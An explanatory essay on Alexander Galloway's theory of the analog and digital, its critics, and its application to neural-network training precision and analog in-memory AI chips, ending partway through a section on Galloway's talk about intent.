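# Alexander R. Galloway's "The Golden Age of Analog" and neural networks

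## What Galloway means by analog and digital

Alexander R. Galloway (born 1974) is an American media theorist and programmer, and a professor in the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication at New York University. His essay "The Golden Age of Analog" appeared in 2022 in the humanities journal *Critical Inquiry* (volume 48, number 2, pages 211–232). Its declared subject is theory and culture, not machine learning. Galloway sets out to define the analog, and then argues that the age of the analog is the present, whereas most people place it before the computer, in the years of vinyl and magnetic tape. His reason is that a concern with sensation, materiality, experience, affect (roughly, feeling as a bodily force), ethics and aesthetics is now everywhere, and he counts all of these as analog concerns. He considers the middle of the twentieth century a digital period in thought as well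 as in engineering, because structuralists then explained language and culture as systems of differences between signs.

The claim depends on what "analog" and "digital" mean. *Digital Theory* (Fazi, Galloway and colleagues, 2025), a book of three essays, starts from minimal definitions. The digital is mediation through discrete units, and the analog is mediation through continuous variation. Mediation here means any way of carrying something from one place or form to another, so a letter, a shadow and a phone call all qualify.

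People more often explain the words with examples, such as a phone and a games console for digital, and a record needle and a sundial for analog. In *What Is the Analog?*, an excerpt he published ahead of the essay, Galloway grants that such answers may be correct but objects that they are correct only by coincidence, since nobody has yet said what property makes a thing digital or analog. Galloway (2023) makes the same objection in *The Digital and the Analog*, the syllabus of a doctoral seminar. The seminar does consider devices, pairing thinkers with objects such as Freud's "mystic writing pad" and Friedrich Kittler's Linux computer, but Galloway wants to base the definition on something else.

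One historical reason is that a definition built on consumer electronics limits the subject to a few companies and a few decades, whereas the alphabet and the whole numbers are discrete systems thousands of years old. His other reason, a more peculiar one, appears in a blog post, *The Paucity of Digital Theory*. He argues that defining is itself a digital act, because it fixes a name and separates what falls under the name from what does not, so the digital requires a definition in a way that other subjects do not. He anticipates the obvious objection that a theory of color need not be blue, and answers that self-reference is built into the digital and not into color. This second reason is much weaker than the historical one, because a clear definition would be useful whatever kind of act defining is.

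### Ratio and proportion

Galloway starts from the word "analog," which comes from the Greek *analogos*. That word contains *logos*, which meant speech or word but also ratio, and by extension reason. He thinks speech and ratio are both orderly arrangements of standard parts. "Cat," "bat" and "mat" recombine existing letters, and 3/4 and 5/8 recombine existing whole numbers. For him, *logos* is the old name for the digital. He was already presenting this mapping in a March 2019 talk, according to DH@UVA's *Alexander Galloway*.

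Galloway follows the etymologist Pierre Chantraine, who gives "in proportion to" as one sense of the prefix *ana-*, so *analogos* means "proportionate." The prefix does not negate *logos*, unlike the *a-* in *alogos*, which means without speech or without ratio and whose mathematical descendant is the irrational number. Galloway therefore does not treat the analog as the opposite of the digital. He calls it a twin or echo in another post, *General Formula for the Digital and the Analog*.

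The same post takes both ideas from Book 5 of Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid defines a ratio as a relation in size between two magnitudes of the same kind, and calls magnitudes proportional when they have the same ratio. Galloway generalizes these definitions into two formulas, which also appear in print in German in Galloway (2020), *Medien und Mathematik*:

Digital: a/b

Analog: a/b = c/d

Galloway's chapter in the 2025 book uses the example of 9/2. Both numbers are whole multiples of the same unit, 1, and their ratio is exactly 4.5. According to Galloway, that value has its identity in the relation between the two whole numbers.

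The digital formula fails for the diagonal of a square whose side is 1, which has length √2. Suppose √2 were p/q, a fraction of whole numbers in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and p must be even too. Writing p as 2k gives 4k² = 2q², or q² = 2k², so q is also even. But a fraction in lowest terms can't have an even numerator and an even denominator, so √2 can't be a ratio of whole numbers. One can still give the length a proper name, "√2," as Galloway notes, and calculate with the name. The analog answer is to draw the square and point at the diagonal.

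Galloway takes Euclid's phrase "of the same kind" to mean that a common unit measures both magnitudes exactly, which is slightly more than Euclid meant. In Book 5, two lengths are of the same kind because both are lengths, so the side and diagonal of a square have a ratio. Euclid introduces the test of a common measure later, in Book 10. Galloway's digital formula is a/b with the restriction that a and b are whole multiples of one unit. His analog formula, a/b = c/d, needs no such restriction. For example, the ratio of diagonal to side is the same in a small square and a large one, so a/b = c/d is true of those four lengths even though no whole numbers express either ratio.

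Galloway's standing example of the analog formula is the camera obscura, a dark room or box with a pinhole in one wall. Suppose a house front 6 meters high, with a door 2 meters high, stands 12 meters from the hole, and the screen is 30 centimeters behind the hole. Light travels through the hole in straight lines, so the image is upside down and smaller by a factor of 0.3/12, or 1/40. The image of the front is 15 centimeters high and the image of the door is 5 centimeters high. Since 2/6 = 5/15, the door is to the house front as the door's image is to the front's image. This proportion is preserved without any counting. If the house has a square window 1 meter wide, its image is a square 2.5 centimeters wide, and the diagonal of the image is still √2 times its side, though nobody has to specify that number.

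Proportion is also the last of four mechanisms Galloway uses to characterize the analog in *What Is the Analog?*. The list is brief, and his later chapter in Fazi and colleagues gives most of the examples needed to understand it.

1. The analog tends to draw many things into one continuous thing. Add a wave to a wave and the result is a single wave of a different shape; mix two colors and the result is one color. The chapter has a formula for this, A + A = A. Galloway warns that this "one" is not a totality or a Whole, which he regards as symbolic notions and hence digital ones.
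2. The elements are unlike one another all the way down, and they relate only through differences of quality. There is no analog alphabet in which to spell them out.
3. The analog builds real forms by transforming qualities. A microphone turns moving air into current in a copper wire, and a loudspeaker turns the current back into moving air. Galloway calls such a passage from one medium into an unlike one transduction, and it is close to the definition of the analog that he borrows from the theorist Brian Massumi.
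4. Identity comes from proportion. A parent and a child with big ears are alike because the ratio of ear to head is alike, though nobody would confuse the two people.

In the same excerpt he writes that the analog "is quite simply the real," with no abstraction and no sampling. He is more careful in *Is the Analog in the Real?*, where he rejects the view that the analog is reality and the digital is representation. He argues that both represent, as "co-equal" modes of mediation, and that the analog is merely "on the side of the real," a phrase he admits is vague. Only the more careful version fits his own example of the camera obscura, because the house on its screen is an image of a house.

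### Symbolic type and the two grades of digitality

The two terms of a digital ratio must belong to a common kind, which Galloway calls a symbolic type. His example is the expression "apples/oranges." A digital system has to reject it because no unit measures both an apple and an orange, although the combination is ordinary in a fruit salad. He compares the rule to data types in programming. A program normally compares whole numbers with whole numbers and true-or-false values with true-or-false values, and the machine runs a check before comparing values of different kinds. The machine has to enforce the difference because all of these values are numbers internally.

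This strictness is useful because parts of one type can be recombined without limit. The numeral 5 or the letter g carries little meaning alone, but people make words and novels from such parts. Such parts also allow two operations that Galloway lists beside the ratio in his chapter in Fazi and colleagues: treating different things as equivalent (A = B) and ranking any two of them (A > B).

Galloway's example of equivalence is Karl Marx's equation "20 yards of linen = 1 coat." Linen and coats are hardly comparable as things to use, but they can be exchanged for each other. This suggests that the type does not reside in the objects. A footnote in the same chapter supports this, perhaps by accident, when Galloway refers to a 3:2 ratio of apples to oranges. Apples and oranges can both be counted in the common unit "piece of fruit" once someone decides to disregard their differences. Galloway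 often calls the digital a decision, and this is the sort of decision he means.

The analog formula also has types, but only within each pair. Suppose a microphone produces 1 millivolt at a pressure of 0.1 pascal and 2 millivolts at 0.2 pascal. Then 0.1/0.2 = 1/2, with pressures on the left and voltages on the right. Each ratio compares two quantities of the same type. The pairs are alike because their ratios are equal, even though pressure and voltage share no type or unit.

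Galloway also distinguishes two grades of digitality, though his wording has changed. *Shaky Distinctions* (2021), an edited email exchange between Galloway and the media historian Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan, defines the lower grade, "Digitality I," as any distinction, any step from one to two. An echo is minimally digital by that measure because there is a sound and its return. "Digitality II" requires a discrete symbolic alphabet, which an echo lacks. *Is the Analog in the Real?* draws the line in much the same place.

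In the 2025 chapter, "Digital I" is the ratio a/b, a relation between two discrete values. "Digital II" begins with symbolic type, when a thing's identity comes from being the same kind of thing as others, and no longer only from being itself.

The later version is mathematically neater, but it separates the two grades less clearly. An echo and its source are two things but not two discrete values, so the echo, which was minimally digital in 2021, seems to no longer qualify in 2025. A ratio also needs terms of the same kind, so Digital I already relies on type, which is officially introduced only in Digital II. Galloway's summary in the chapter partly returns to the older order, in which any amount of distinction comes first and symbolic type second. The upper grade is more stable. In both versions it means a stock of discrete symbols, all of one type, that people or machines can recombine,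 and this is the sense specific enough to distinguish an alphabet from an echo.

### Geoghegan's objections

Geoghegan approached the exchange through a history of the computer screen that begins with radar, which combined digital computation, electronics and analog display in one feedback loop. He doubts that the distinction between analog and digital describes any machines beyond a few exceptional or hypothetical ones.

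Geoghegan's sharpest question to Galloway is about the formula a/b = c/d. It defines the analog, but it consists of separate terms joined by an equals sign, so it is itself discrete symbolism. Geoghegan also suspects that every representation needs a cut between the thing that represents and the thing it stands for, and Galloway calls such a cut digital.

When a person speaks, Galloway accepts that there is a cut between the vocal cords and the air, and he introduces Digitality I to make room for it. But he denies that the process uses an alphabet of symbols. The cords shake and the air shakes, but no "cord symbol" crosses the gap and turns into an "air symbol."

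The objection about notation is weaker than it looks. Writing a relation in letters does not make it a relation between letters. The sides and diagonals of the two squares stand in proportion whether or not anyone writes the proportion down, and no pair of whole numbers expresses the ratio of side to diagonal. Geoghegan is partly right about the cut. If every distinction is digital in the lower grade, then everything that represents anything is digital in that grade, and only the alphabet can separate digital from analog. Galloway seems to accept this. His chapter in Fazi and colleagues describes the two halves of the analog formula as digital kernels that become the raw material of an analog relation.

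Geoghegan asks whether most "analog" instruments are both analog and digital, and Galloway agrees that most if not all existing media technologies are mixtures. He gives the example of a wave, which is continuous but has countable peaks and troughs. He says he keeps the contrast sharp for teaching. He had already conceded in 2020 that the division was somewhat forced.

Geoghegan argues that a definition of a chair should pick out features that most chairs have, but Galloway's definition of the analog leaves out the cuts and symbolic elements that the telegraph, cinema and photography all use. A definition that no real artifact fits looks to him like idealism. Galloway replies that all definitions are a kind of idealism, and that an abstraction can be real in its effects. The digital is a construction, but so is the money form, and Marx could write about that without promoting it. This is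 a fair answer to anyone who thinks the digital can be dismissed once it is shown to be a construction.

Galloway's argument is weaker when he treats "shaky" and "hybrid" as words from the analog tradition, which have no place in a digital definition of the digital. Geoghegan calls this a tautology, with some justification, since nothing could count against the definition if evidence of mixture is always ruled out. Galloway embraces the charge, saying that tautology belongs to the subject because Euclid defines the unit as whatever is one. That defense may work for arithmetic, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to classify a radar set.

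Galloway could have defended himself better in his own terms, because the two grades handle Geoghegan's counterexamples rather well when applied to each part of a machine separately. A telegraph that carries Morse code has an alphabet of dots, dashes and gaps, so it is digital in the full sense, however old it is. A film is a string of separate frames, so it has cuts, but the frames come from no fixed alphabet, and light and dark vary by degrees within each frame. "Analog" and "digital" then describe operations, and one machine may perform both kinds. Geoghegan's objection does rule out classifying whole machines as analog or digital, or assuming that the answer for one layer of a machine holds for the next. Galloway readily admits that digital media are ultimately fluctuating analog signals, but he insists, against Kittler, that the software exists too.

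## Postwar theory: why the golden age is now

Theorists can also break their material into discrete terms and recombine them, or they can follow a quality as it varies. Galloway argues that theory in the humanities has moved from the first approach to the second. His "golden age" therefore refers to a style of thought, not to machine learning or to hardware, which became steadily more digital over the same decades.

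Galloway first points out that structuralism and poststructuralism developed while governments, universities and companies were installing digital computers. Structuralism arose in the middle of the twentieth century, and the poststructuralists who followed doubted that systems of signs were ever stable or complete. Both schools worked mainly with symbols and the logical relations between them, so their thinkers were digital by his definition, whether or not they had ever seen a computer. By the same definition, the themes he finds everywhere today are analog, because feelings and sensations vary by degrees and are not made up of discrete symbols.

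The two fields did have contact, though their shared dates alone prove little. Fazi and colleagues trace modern discussion of "analog" and "digital" to the Macy Conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. At the seventh conference, in March 1950, John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and others debated what the words meant. The literary critic Anthony Wilden later brought the debate into the humanities. *Believing in the (Analogico-)Digital* (Buckley, 2011) describes Wilden's 1972 book *System and Structure* as an attempt to connect the two fields.

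### A myth and a snowman

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss gave structuralism one of its best-known analyses in a 1955 essay on myth. He broke the story of Oedipus and his family into short events and grouped them by theme:

| Kinship overvalued | Kinship undervalued | Monsters killed | Names that suggest trouble walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmus searches for his sister Europa | The Spartoi, born from the earth, kill one another | Cadmus kills the dragon | Labdacus ("lame") |
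| Oedipus marries his mother | Oedipus kills his father | Oedipus kills the Sphinx | Laius ("left-sided") |
| Antigone buries her brother against orders | Eteocles kills his brother | | Oedipus ("swollen foot") |

The first two columns are plainly opposites, and Lévi-Strauss thought the last two were as well. The monsters belong to the earth, so killing them denies that humans come from the earth. The names affirm it, because people in myths who emerge from the earth often walk badly at first. He concluded that the first column is to the second as the fourth is to the third. He also concluded that the myth helps a society live with the contradiction between its belief that humans sprang from the soil and its knowledge that everyone has two parents. Each event gets its meaning from its place in the table. Lévi-Strauss expected larger analyses to need punched cards and IBM equipment.

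Massumi's mid-1990s essay *The Autonomy of Affect* starts with a wordless short film that German television used as filler between programs. A man builds a snowman on his roof, watches it begin to melt, takes it to the mountains, says goodbye and leaves. Parents complained that the film frightened their children. A team under Hertha Sturm then tested nine-year-olds on the original and on two versions with a voice-over, one that described each step factually and one that added a few phrases about the mood. The children found the factual version the least pleasant and remembered it worst. They liked the wordless version best and remembered the emotional one best. When they rated single scenes, they found the sadder ones more pleasant. Their hearts beat faster during the factual version, but their skin responded most strongly to the wordless one.

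Massumi infers that an image has both a conventional meaning, such as "sad," and an intensity, which is the strength and duration of its effect on the body. He equates intensity with affect. The meaning does not determine the intensity, and at the level of intensity "sad" and "pleasant" no longer exclude each other. Words can amplify the intensity, as the few emotional phrases did, or dampen it, as the factual commentary did. One study of nine-year-olds is a weak basis for a theory of images, and Massumi's reading of the measurements is puzzling in places. He contrasts the fall in skin resistance under the factual version with the faster heartbeat, though physiologists normally take both as signs of arousal.

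The two analyses differ as Galloway's thesis requires. Lévi-Strauss explains a story by the positions of its parts, while Massumi explains a film by a bodily response that no label captures. Massumi rejects the older method, writing that structure "is the place where nothing ever happens," because its rules fix every permutation in advance. He also complains that cultural theory, including poststructuralism, still takes its whole vocabulary from theories of signification. This is good evidence for Galloway, because Massumi worked in the field and was asking for the change that Galloway later described.

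However, Lévi-Strauss's conclusion has the form a/b = c/d, which is Galloway's formula for the analog. Galloway could answer that whole numbers also form proportions, as in 2/4 = 3/6, and that Lévi-Strauss's terms are digital because they all come from one small stock of discrete themes. Massumi divides meaning from intensity, which makes his analysis digital in Galloway's weaker sense, where any distinction counts, but he doesn't break intensity down into a set of discrete symbols. The contrast between Lévi-Strauss and Massumi therefore holds if "digital" means a stock of recombinable symbols.

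### The analog age before the computer

The sound scholar Jonathan Sterne argues in *Analog* that people invented the analog age in retrospect, though it is usually dated by its machines, from the phonograph to the cassette. Using the *Oxford English Dictionary*, he dates the use of "analog" for computers to 1941, for watches to 1972 and for recordings, in writing about music, only to 1979. The sense "old-fashioned" dates from 1993. Few people who owned a gramophone in 1920 could have thought of it as analog, and such machines often struck their first audiences as cold or artificial. Sterne mentions Henri Bergson on film and Sigmund Freud on the phonograph.

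Sterne thinks nostalgia for the analog depends on a strange account of history, in which media, the human senses and the world were in harmony for about a hundred years, between an age of writing and an age of code. He finds this assumption in Kittler and Massumi. Peters (2016), introducing the published version of Sterne's essay in *Keywords*, sums up its view of the analog as "subsequent to the digital."

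This helps Galloway, who also denies that the analog is a lost era. It may also explain why scholars took up analog themes when they did, because computers were everywhere and people wanted a word for whatever computers seemed to leave out. But Sterne's proposed definition would rule out Galloway's golden age. He wants to limit "analog" to a technical process in which one quality represents another. A synthesizer qualifies if a control voltage sets its pitch, but a violin does not. By that standard, a book about touch or grief is not analog, and Galloway's use of the word is an example of the overly broad usage that Sterne criticizes.

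Galloway's best defense is that he defines the analog by continuous variation and proportion, not simply as "whatever isn't digital." The defense works for sensation, which varies by degrees. It works less well for ethics, which he also lists as an analog concern, because much of ethics consists of rules. Massumi offers a clue to why ethics is on the list when he takes the title of Spinoza's *Ethics* as a name for the study of affect. Ethics in that tradition concerns what bodies can do and undergo, and only this kind of ethics fits Galloway's list.

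A list of topics is also weak evidence of a style. Lévi-Strauss wrote at length about taste and smell in *The Raw and the Cooked* (1964), but he treated them as pairs of opposites, such as fresh and rotten. Galloway knows that a work's style can differ from its subject. In *The Paucity of Digital Theory* he calls his next book "explicitly analog" although it is about computers, and he says that a digital theory would be inspired by structuralism and rationalism, not empiricism or pragmatism. To support the thesis, he needs to show that scholars of sensation and affect think in an analog way. Massumi clearly does. Galloway's other example in *What Is the Analog?* is the theorist Kaja Silverman, who turned from difference to analogy in two successive books.

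### Deleuze

Gilles Deleuze published his major books between the 1960s and the early 1990s, and surveys usually list him among the poststructuralists. If theory in those decades was digital, he should be a digital thinker, and many readers during the first internet boom thought he was. They connected his term "the virtual" with virtual reality, and the rhizome, his and Félix Guattari's image of a root system without a center, with computer networks.

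Galloway thinks they were wrong and credits Massumi with seeing this early. Deleuze's virtual is a realm of potential, not a simulation, and a rhizome spreads by sprouting, without any symbolic code. Galloway's example of an analog relation is Deleuze and Guattari's wasp and orchid, two unlike beings that affect each other though they share no symbols. In his exchange with Geoghegan, Galloway adds that Deleuze treats language as a secondary effect and the human subject as a "fold," a kind of curve. He concedes that this reading is idiosyncratic.

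Deleuze's own remarks support it. In his 1981 book on the painter Francis Bacon, he wrote that an analog synthesizer connects unlike elements directly, while a digital one first converts them into uniform binary code. He considered painting the most analog of the arts. In *Deleuze's Analog and Digital Communication; Isomorphism; and Aesthetic Analogy* (2009), Corry Shores takes up the distinction as part of a critique of uploading minds to computers.

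The main counterevidence is Deleuze's short "Postscript on the Societies of Control," a widely read account of power exercised through codes and passwords. Fazi and colleagues see a "peculiar mismatch" between the essay's insight into digital life and his philosophy of folds and continuous planes. But the mismatch is between subject and style, and Deleuze could describe a digital society in analog terms.

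If Galloway is right about Deleuze, he can't also be right that all poststructuralism, in the usual sense of the term, was digital. He can still say that Deleuze was an exception whose influence came later. Massumi, whom Galloway calls the first great Deleuzian in North America, translated Deleuze and Guattari's *A Thousand Plateaus* into English in 1987 and then helped found affect theory. On this account, the golden age began when many scholars adopted a way of thinking that a few had practiced all along. Fazi and colleagues count Aristotle among the philosophers of continuity, so the golden age can't have begun with the invention of analog thought.

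### The superiority of the analog

The fifth chapter of Massumi's *Parables for the Virtual* (2002) is titled "On the Superiority of the Analog." For Massumi, the digital is a way of coding alternative states as numbers and running through them in sequence. The analog is a process of transformation, as when heat becomes pain, and he identifies it with sensation. He argues that code reaches people only through such transformations. A digital recording of a song begins as vibrating air and has to become vibrating air again before anyone can hear it, so the digital depends on the analog. That is true of listening, but it doesn't make the digital inferior, just as depending on ink or a screen doesn't make a novel inferior to them.

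Galloway reduces the position to a formula in non.copyriot's *massumis matheme*, a repost of one of his blog entries:

ℝ > ℕ

Here ℝ is the continuum of real numbers, ℕ is the natural numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Galloway defines ">" as "is superior to." He notes that the formula also holds in the ordinary sense of size, as Georg Cantor proved. Given any endless numbered list of decimals between 0 and 1, one can write a new decimal whose nth digit is 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. The new number differs from every number on the list, so no list contains all the real numbers. This doesn't help Massumi, because being larger doesn't make a set better. The proof also relies on writing the numbers of the continuum as digits.

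Galloway says he admires Massumi's candor but does not share his view. He objects politically to Massumi's later book *99 Theses on the Revaluation of Value*, which calls for separating value from quantity. Massumi proposes a platform on which bots would detect "qualitative potentials" in people's online activity and extract values for the intensity of their feelings. To Galloway this sounds like Google's business plan, and he calls the genre "Google Deleuzianism." The criticism is fair, because Massumi presents as postcapitalist something advertising companies already do.

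Galloway and his 2025 co-authors call the belief in the analog's superiority "analog chauvinism." They regard it as part of a reaction to the digital enthusiasm of the 1990s, in which scholars of the 2000s and 2010s insisted on "matter," often without defining it. They object that if reality is continuous and discreteness is only an illusion on top of it, the real effects of digital systems come to look like a kind of lie. They see the same attitude in critics of AI hype who appeal to embodiment, and they warn that "seeking refuge in poetry or nature will not save us either." These objections mostly concern the belief's consequences, which don't settle whether it is true. The four also disagree on an alternative. Galloway treats analog and digital as equal kinds of representation, whereas M. Beatrice Fazi thinks representation is to a large extent always digital.

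Galloway therefore does not mean "golden age" as praise. He told Geoghegan that he now calls for "a return to the digital in the name of the political."

### Sorting and dating

In *Flesh and Affect*, a review of Galloway's 2021 book *Uncomputable*, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai (2022) makes an objection that also applies to the essay. Galloway sets computation against lived experience, intuition, flesh and affect. Appadurai replies that nobody can criticize a binary system well with a method that repeats its binary form. The essay repeats that form by sorting thinkers into two groups. Galloway answered a similar complaint from Geoghegan by saying that he offers a digital definition of the digital, which can coexist with an analog one. That answer is reasonable for a definition but less so for a history of ideas, because some thinkers, such as Deleuze, fit the two groups badly.

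Appadurai also argues that the true counterpart of computation is calculation, because algorithms are recipes and have no essential connection with numbers. This objection is weaker, because a recipe in separate, repeatable steps is digital by Galloway's definition even if it contains no numbers.

A more serious difficulty is that a golden age has to be dated, yet Galloway admits to Geoghegan that his approach is open to the charge of ignoring history. He says he chose this approach deliberately, because the digital appears to be outside time. The two positions are compatible if the definitions of digital and analog stay fixed while scholars' interest in them changes, much as the definition of a prime number stays fixed while mathematicians' interest in primes rises and falls. But the thesis is then an ordinary claim about what most scholars were doing in 1965 and what most are doing now.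 Testing it would take a broad survey of what they published, whereas Galloway argues from a handful of prominent names.

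## A neural network: continuous mathematics on discrete numbers

Galloway's definitions are easier to test on a machine than on a generation of scholars, because we can follow every step the machine takes. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers using many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. It is a difficult case for the definitions because textbooks describe it with the mathematics of smooth curves, but an ordinary computer runs it using only discrete numbers.

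### One neuron

The basic unit of a network is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Take a neuron with inputs 0.5 and −1 and weights 1.0 and 0.25. Its sum is

0.5 × 1.0 + (−1) × 0.25 = 0.25

A common curve is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped function that turns any sum s into a number between 0 and 1. Here the output is about 0.562. If the first weight rises to 1.1, the sum becomes 0.30 and the output about 0.574. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, and training depends on this.

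Suppose the right answer for these inputs is 1. One can measure the error by squaring the gap, which gives (1 − 0.562)², or about 0.192. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, meaning the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The slope is about −0.108 for the first weight and 0.216 for the second, so the error shrinks if the first weight goes up and the second goes down. The list of slopes is the gradient, and training moves every weight a small step against its slope:

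new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.03, the first weight rises by about 0.003, to 1.003, and the second falls to about 0.2435. The output rises from 0.562 to 0.564. Large networks have billions of weights in many layers, but the rule is the same. The training program repeats the step many times, usually estimating the slopes from a small sample of the examples.

*What Is the Analog?* classes both the gradient and the curve as analog. By "gradient" Galloway may just mean a gradual transition, as between two colors, but he also calls a tangent line an abstraction of a curve by strictly analog means. That describes training rather well. The slope of the error curve at a point is the steepness of its tangent there, so each training step treats the curve as if it were the tangent and moves a short way along it.

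### Steps that disappear

On a computer, rounding can erase the step from 1.0 to 1.003. Many training programs use bfloat16, a format with 16 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for a power of two and seven for the remaining digits. Seven bits allow only 128 values from 1 up to 2, so the numbers just above 1 are 1/128, or 0.0078125, apart. The computer therefore rounds 1.003 to 1, the nearest available value. A thousand identical steps would leave the weight at 1, although together they should have added 3. The second weight does change, because the gaps just below 0.25 are only about 0.001, and the computer rounds 0.2435 to roughly 0.2432.

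In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020), Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 16-bit numbers throughout and ordinary rounding, accuracy was 16% lower on the training data and 7% lower on the validation data than with 32-bit numbers. They traced the drop in accuracy to the weight updates, since rounding elsewhere in the calculation did little harm. They also proved, for a class of smooth error functions, that rounding stops the weights some distance short of their best values, and that this limit gets worse as the steps get smaller. With exact numbers, smaller steps normally let the weights get closer. The discreteness of the numbers therefore changes how training behaves.

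The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, where the gap above 1 is about a ten-millionth, and to use 16 bits for most other values. Zamirai and colleagues studied two remedies that need no 32-bit copy. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random. It turns 1.003 into 1.0078125 about 38% of the time and into 1 otherwise, so the results average 1.003. Kahan summation keeps the rounding error in a second number, which, as *Collage* (2024) explains, accumulates the lost updates until they are large enough to change the weight. After one step of 0.003, the weight is still 1 and the second number holds 0.003. Another step brings the total to 0.006, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the weight rounds up and the second number holds the overshoot of about 0.0018. In tests on seven applications, stochastic rounding matched 32-bit training on five.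 Kahan summation eliminated the remaining differences but doubled the memory for weights.

These remedies use more digits, chance or bookkeeping to approximate a continuum more closely, but they are all digital. Training still depends on the smooth function, even though no computer stores it. Rounding turns a smooth curve into a staircase, whose slope is zero on every step and undefined at every edge, so a program that used that slope would never change a weight. Programs instead use the formula for the slope of the smooth curve and round the result. For the sigmoid, that formula is the output times one minus the output, here 0.562 × 0.438.

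Galloway, who programs, notes in his chapter in Fazi and colleagues that programmers use integers for digital values and floating-point numbers, the family that includes bfloat16, to "approximate analog values." But calculating a curve with discrete numbers doesn't make the calculation continuous. This is the answer to Geoghegan's objection about notation, applied in reverse.

### The four mechanisms

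*What Is the Analog?* does not discuss neural networks, but its four mechanisms can be used to test whether a system is analog. One of them, the merging of many things into one, can't show this, because digital operations merge things too. A neuron merges its inputs, and nobody can recover them from the sum 0.25, just as nobody can recover two waves from their combined shape. But 7 + 5 = 12 also merges two numbers into one, and arithmetic is Galloway's model of the digital. In *#NOTALLDIGITALHUMANITIES* (Bode and Galloway 2025), a conversation with the literary scholar Katherine Bode, Galloway treats much the same operation, going from many inputs to few outputs or even one, as the reduction typical of quantification.

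Another mechanism requires elements that are fundamentally unlike one another. The network does not meet this requirement at all. Its inputs may have begun as the brightness of a pixel or the loudness of a sound, but the neuron receives only numbers, all of one symbolic type. The bfloat16 format even has an alphabet in a fairly literal sense, because 16 bits can form exactly 65,536 patterns.

The network also does not transform one quality into another. Each layer passes numbers to the next, whereas in Galloway's example of the voice, no symbol passes from the vocal cords to the air. Transduction happens at the edges of the system, for instance where a camera turns light into electric charge.

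Some neural networks preserve proportion, but this doesn't make them analog either, because whole numbers can also stand in proportion. If both inputs double, the neuron's sum doubles too, from 0.25 to 0.5, but the sigmoid's output rises only from 0.562 to 0.622. Many networks replace the sigmoid with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the output doubles as well. A network built only from such neurons, with no constants added to the sums, preserves the proportion from its inputs to its outputs, apart from rounding.

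The deciding criterion has to be symbolic type, which makes a network on an ordinary computer digital in Galloway's full sense. His examples are less helpful. He lists the synapse, the junction between nerve cells, with the integers and the alphabet among digital technologies. He doesn't explain why, though he may be thinking of how a nerve cell either fires or doesn't. But a network's weights correspond to the strengths of synapses, which vary by degrees.

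### Weights as conductances

Engineers can also run a network on a chip that stores each weight as the conductance of a memory device, which is how easily current flows through it. *ROMER* (2026) describes the usual layout, a grid of these devices in which the voltage on each row represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its voltage times its conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from each column add up in a shared wire.

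Galloway's analog formula fits this operation closely. When two voltages are applied across the same conductance, the ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the currents, just as air pressure and voltage stay in proportion in a microphone. The currents merge into one, and voltage, conductance and current are different kinds of quantities. The multiplication and addition are now analog by his definition, although the network is still the same mathematical function.

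Actual chips mix continuous and discrete quantities. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one that IBM and Micron built on flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives. The engineers set each conductance to one of 16 target levels, so the weights start from a small set of values. Inputs arrive as 8-bit numbers, and the chip turns them into electrical pulses. Since conductance can't be negative, each weight uses four devices, and the chip subtracts the current in one column from the current in another. At the end of a column, the current repeatedly fills small capacitors while a counter records how many times they fill. Any leftover charge is too small to count and would be lost, like the 0.003 in the training example, but the chip can carry it into the next round of counting, an electrical form of Kahan summation.

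The team tested the chip on an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The chip did the multiplications that involve weights, and software did the rest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the network was right 95.96% of the time, against 96.39% in software alone. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was right 76.57% of the time, against 79.8% in software alone.

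The analog flash chip compares less favorably on energy. It performed 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, with errors comparable to those of 3-bit weights. The same paper lists a fully digital chip that also computes inside its memory and reaches 62.84 trillion with 8-bit weights, though that figure excludes the energy for reloading weights. The flash chip's main advantage is its density of 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, about 35 times that of the digital chip.

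Energy savings may depend on how much of the calculation stays analog. *Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures* reports a prototype that performs a full set of operations in analog, avoiding most conversions to and from digital numbers. The prototype used 0.09 millijoules per operation of a transformer block, a component of language models. A graphics processor used 5.37 millijoules, and an analog accelerator for multiplication and addition used 0.32.

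Analog weights also drift over time. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports average accuracy only 1.8% below the digital reference for a small language model. But drift in the conductances lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, until recalibration cut the loss to less than 1%. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, note that noise and limits on inputs and outputs make unmodified large language models perform worse on such chips than they do even with 4-bit numbers. Galloway's distinction helps to explain these problems. A digital circuit can restore a slightly weakened 1 to a full 1 because it has only two symbols to choose from, whereas a conductance that has drifted is just another possible value.

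### Three senses of intent

Galloway discusses AI directly in "Digitality and Intent," a talk he gave at the University of Michigan alongside the literary scholar Nan Z. Da. He published the text soon after "The Golden Age of Analog." The two speakers wanted to know how the measurable features of a text relate to what its author intended. Galloway distinguishes three senses of "intent."

Data science defines a user's intent by features. A feature is any difference that someone can measure, such as how often the user clicks on a link, and engineers assume that enough features add up to what the user wants. Each kind of measurement is one dimension, so 17 kinds make a 17-dimensional space. Galloway points out that such spaces are less exotic than they sound, since piano music has 88 dimensions, one for each key. He attributes much of AI's recent success to these spaces. The neuron above works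 in a two-dimensional space, with a measurement of 0.5 on one axis and −1 on the other.

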